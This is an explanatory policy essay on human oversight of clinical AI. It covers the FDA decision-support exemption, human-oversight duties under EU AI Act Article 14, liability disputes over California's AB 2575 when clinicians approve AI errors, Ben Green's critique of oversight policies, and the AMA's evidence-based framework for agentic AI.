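### Being able to check the advice

The federal exemption favours advisory designs because developers can avoid the cost and delay of FDA review by giving clinicians advice they can check. Adding an approval gate does not help a product qualify. Suppose one company sells software that recommends a dose and displays its sources, and physicians can ignore the recommendation or copy it into an order within seconds. Another sells a risk score from a model that nobody can interpret, but its software blocks any action until a physician signs. The first product can qualify for the exemption, while the second fails the fourth criterion despite its gate.

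It is reasonable to require that physicians be able to check a recommendation before requiring them to sign it, because a signature is worth little if they can't. But the fourth criterion concerns the purpose of the software, not what physicians do with it. A product can meet the criterion if every physician has a link to the guideline, even if none of them ever opens it.

Showing the basis for a recommendation can also make wrong advice more persuasive, as it seemed to in the earlier experiment with 46 physicians. A developer who adds sources to qualify for the exemption may therefore lead clinicians to rely more on the software when it is wrong. The sources help when the software is right, so the overall effect depends on its error rate, which an exempt developer doesn't have to measure for the FDA.

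The FDA or Congress could address part of this problem by making the exemption depend on a test in which ordinary clinicians use the software on cases with known errors. The developer would have to publish how many of the errors the clinicians catch. This would cost developers much less than a full device review, and it would measure whether clinicians actually review the basis of the advice.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

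The European Union also legislates for the ability to intervene. Article 14 of its 2024 AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI in medical devices if an independent body has to assess the device before sale, as most diagnostic software requires. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults;
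- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each output. The EU could have written such a rule, since the same article generally requires two people to separately verify a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, before anyone acts on it. The Act has no equivalent for a diagnosis or a drug dose. The power to "reverse" an output also suggests that some outputs may take effect before anyone has looked at them. Either an advisory-only design or an approval gate can satisfy the article, and retrospective review might too if the harm is reversible.

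The Act also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is useful because overseers need to be able to change the decision. The duty on automation bias seems less promising, since training physicians in AI didn't stop wrong advice from lowering their scores in the Pakistani trial.

Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Control*, argue that human oversight of every AI output is not always practical or necessary. They suggest guidelines that match oversight to potential harm, with human verification for high-stakes uses such as diagnosis, triage and treatment. Such guidelines would go further than Article 14 for high-stakes outputs and leave reviewers more time to check them.

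None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The EU had planned to apply them to AI in regulated products from August 2027, but a 2026 amendment postponed this to 2 August 2028.

### Who answers for an approved mistake

A requirement to approve AI output can also change who is liable when the output is wrong. Suppose the software drafts a dose change using another patient's blood result, a physician signs it at the end of a long queue, and the patient is harmed. The patient could sue the physician, the hospital or the developer. The developer may argue that the physician's failure to notice the mistake was a "superseding cause", a later act that breaks the link between an earlier fault and the harm. If a court accepts this argument, the developer can avoid liability because of an approval step that was meant to protect the patient.

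AB 2575, another California bill of 2026, would have barred the defence that the clinician was to blame. The California Legislature's *Bill Text* applied the ban to anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software, so it would have covered hospitals as well as vendors. California already prevents such defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but without the bill they may still try to blame the clinician.

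Putting all the blame on the reviewer is hard to justify, because she often has the least power to prevent the error. In the earlier example, an AI gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and the reviewer catches 30% of those mistakes, so 35 get through. If the developer halves the number of wrong drafts, 17 or 18 get through. To match that, the reviewer would have to raise her catch rate to 65%. She can't retrain the model, she may not know which kinds of case it gets wrong, and the hospital decides how many drafts she has to review in an hour.

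Employees may not have chosen to use the software either. In April, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) reproduced the argument that because employers force healthcare workers to use AI tools, the workers shouldn't be liable for the tools' errors when they exercise professional judgement. AB 2575 would also have banned retaliation against workers for following or overriding AI advice. Without such protection, a nurse could face blame for harm if she follows wrong advice and discipline if she rejects it. A supporter quoted in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine* calls this a "double bind".

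Hospitals and physicians' groups replied that patients are safer when a professional remains accountable. In a letter to the state Senate, the California Hospital Association and its allies argued that AB 2575 would let workers override the software without review or supervision, "which could lead to patient harm". David Simon, a spokesman for the association, told Capitol Weekly that a clinician whose override hurt a patient would be shielded from remedial action. Liz Ortega, the bill's author, denied that this was the intention and said clinicians would still have to meet the standard of care.

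Even without this bill, there is a good case for making a named person responsible. Only a licensed human can practise medicine in California, and the Medical Board of California can discipline a physician but not a language model. If a physician is named, an injured patient knows whom to ask for an explanation. A physician who knows she will have to explain herself has a reason to open the blood result, and she can stop the order if it looks wrong. A developer in another state may be much harder for the patient to reach, and its terms of service may limit what it pays, as Doctronic's did.

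But naming a responsible clinician doesn't guarantee compensation. The standard of care is what other reasonably careful physicians would have done in the same circumstances. If most competent physicians would have missed the error, the one who signed could argue that she met the standard. The patient would then need a claim against the hospital or the developer, and a superseding-cause defence would hurt the patient most in that situation if a court accepted it.

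These aims don't conflict if the law divides responsibility for the mistake. The clinician can be responsible for opening and considering the relevant results, the hospital for the queue it gave her, and the developer for the error in the draft. AB 2575's clause on superseding causes would have fitted this division, because it removed one defence for the companies without giving clinicians immunity from negligence claims. Newsom vetoed the bill for other reasons. According to Holland & Knight, he objected to its impractical standard of evidence and to giving the state labor commissioner, who has no medical expertise, the job of judging clinical standards.

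### Green's critique and the AMA's alternative

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people generally can't do the checking these policies require. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because promising human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and for the agency and its vendor to avoid responsibility when it fails.

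Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Green writes about government, but much of his argument also applies to medicine. Illinois's law requires a therapist's approval but doesn't require any evidence that therapists notice bad AI plans. A legislature that followed Green would first ask a clinic to show that its therapists notice them, for example by testing them with planted errors.

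Green's critique is less convincing as a reason to drop approval rules. Reviewers who catch a third of dangerous drafts still protect some patients, and a poor check can be better than none if the hospital would use the software anyway. The critique is strongest when the hospital uses the software because review is promised, since the fair comparison is then with care that doesn't use it.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organisation, published a framework on 13 October 2026 that also puts evidence first. It covers "agentic" AI that performs clinical functions. According to a legal summary that Kallur co-wrote, its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". It asks a clinic to settle four matters:

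- which task the AI performs, for which patients and in what setting;
- what evidence shows that it can do the task, and what happens if it fails;
- what it may do, and what human or institutional oversight it needs;
- who is accountable for the risks and results.

Under the framework, accountability depends on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. This answers the liability argument better than a rule that the last person to sign is responsible. A physician given ten seconds to review each draft would bear less of the blame, and the managers who set that limit would bear more. The principle is sound even though it benefits physicians, whom the AMA represents.

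Unlike a fixed approval law, the framework allows the AI's authority to grow or shrink. A clinic might require clinicians to approve every renewal of an allergy tablet at first, then let the software renew some without approval once the clinic had enough evidence. It would require approval again if the error rate rose or the vendor changed the model. In Illinois, by contrast, therapists must approve every AI treatment plan, however well the software performs.

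The drawback of this flexibility is that the framework isn't binding, and a clinic that saves money by removing a gate has a reason to accept weak evidence. As in Utah's first phase, a clean record over a few hundred cases would leave the true error rate quite uncertain, even though it can sound impressive. Green would also have someone outside the organisation approve the evidence, which would make it harder for the clinic to lower its own standard.
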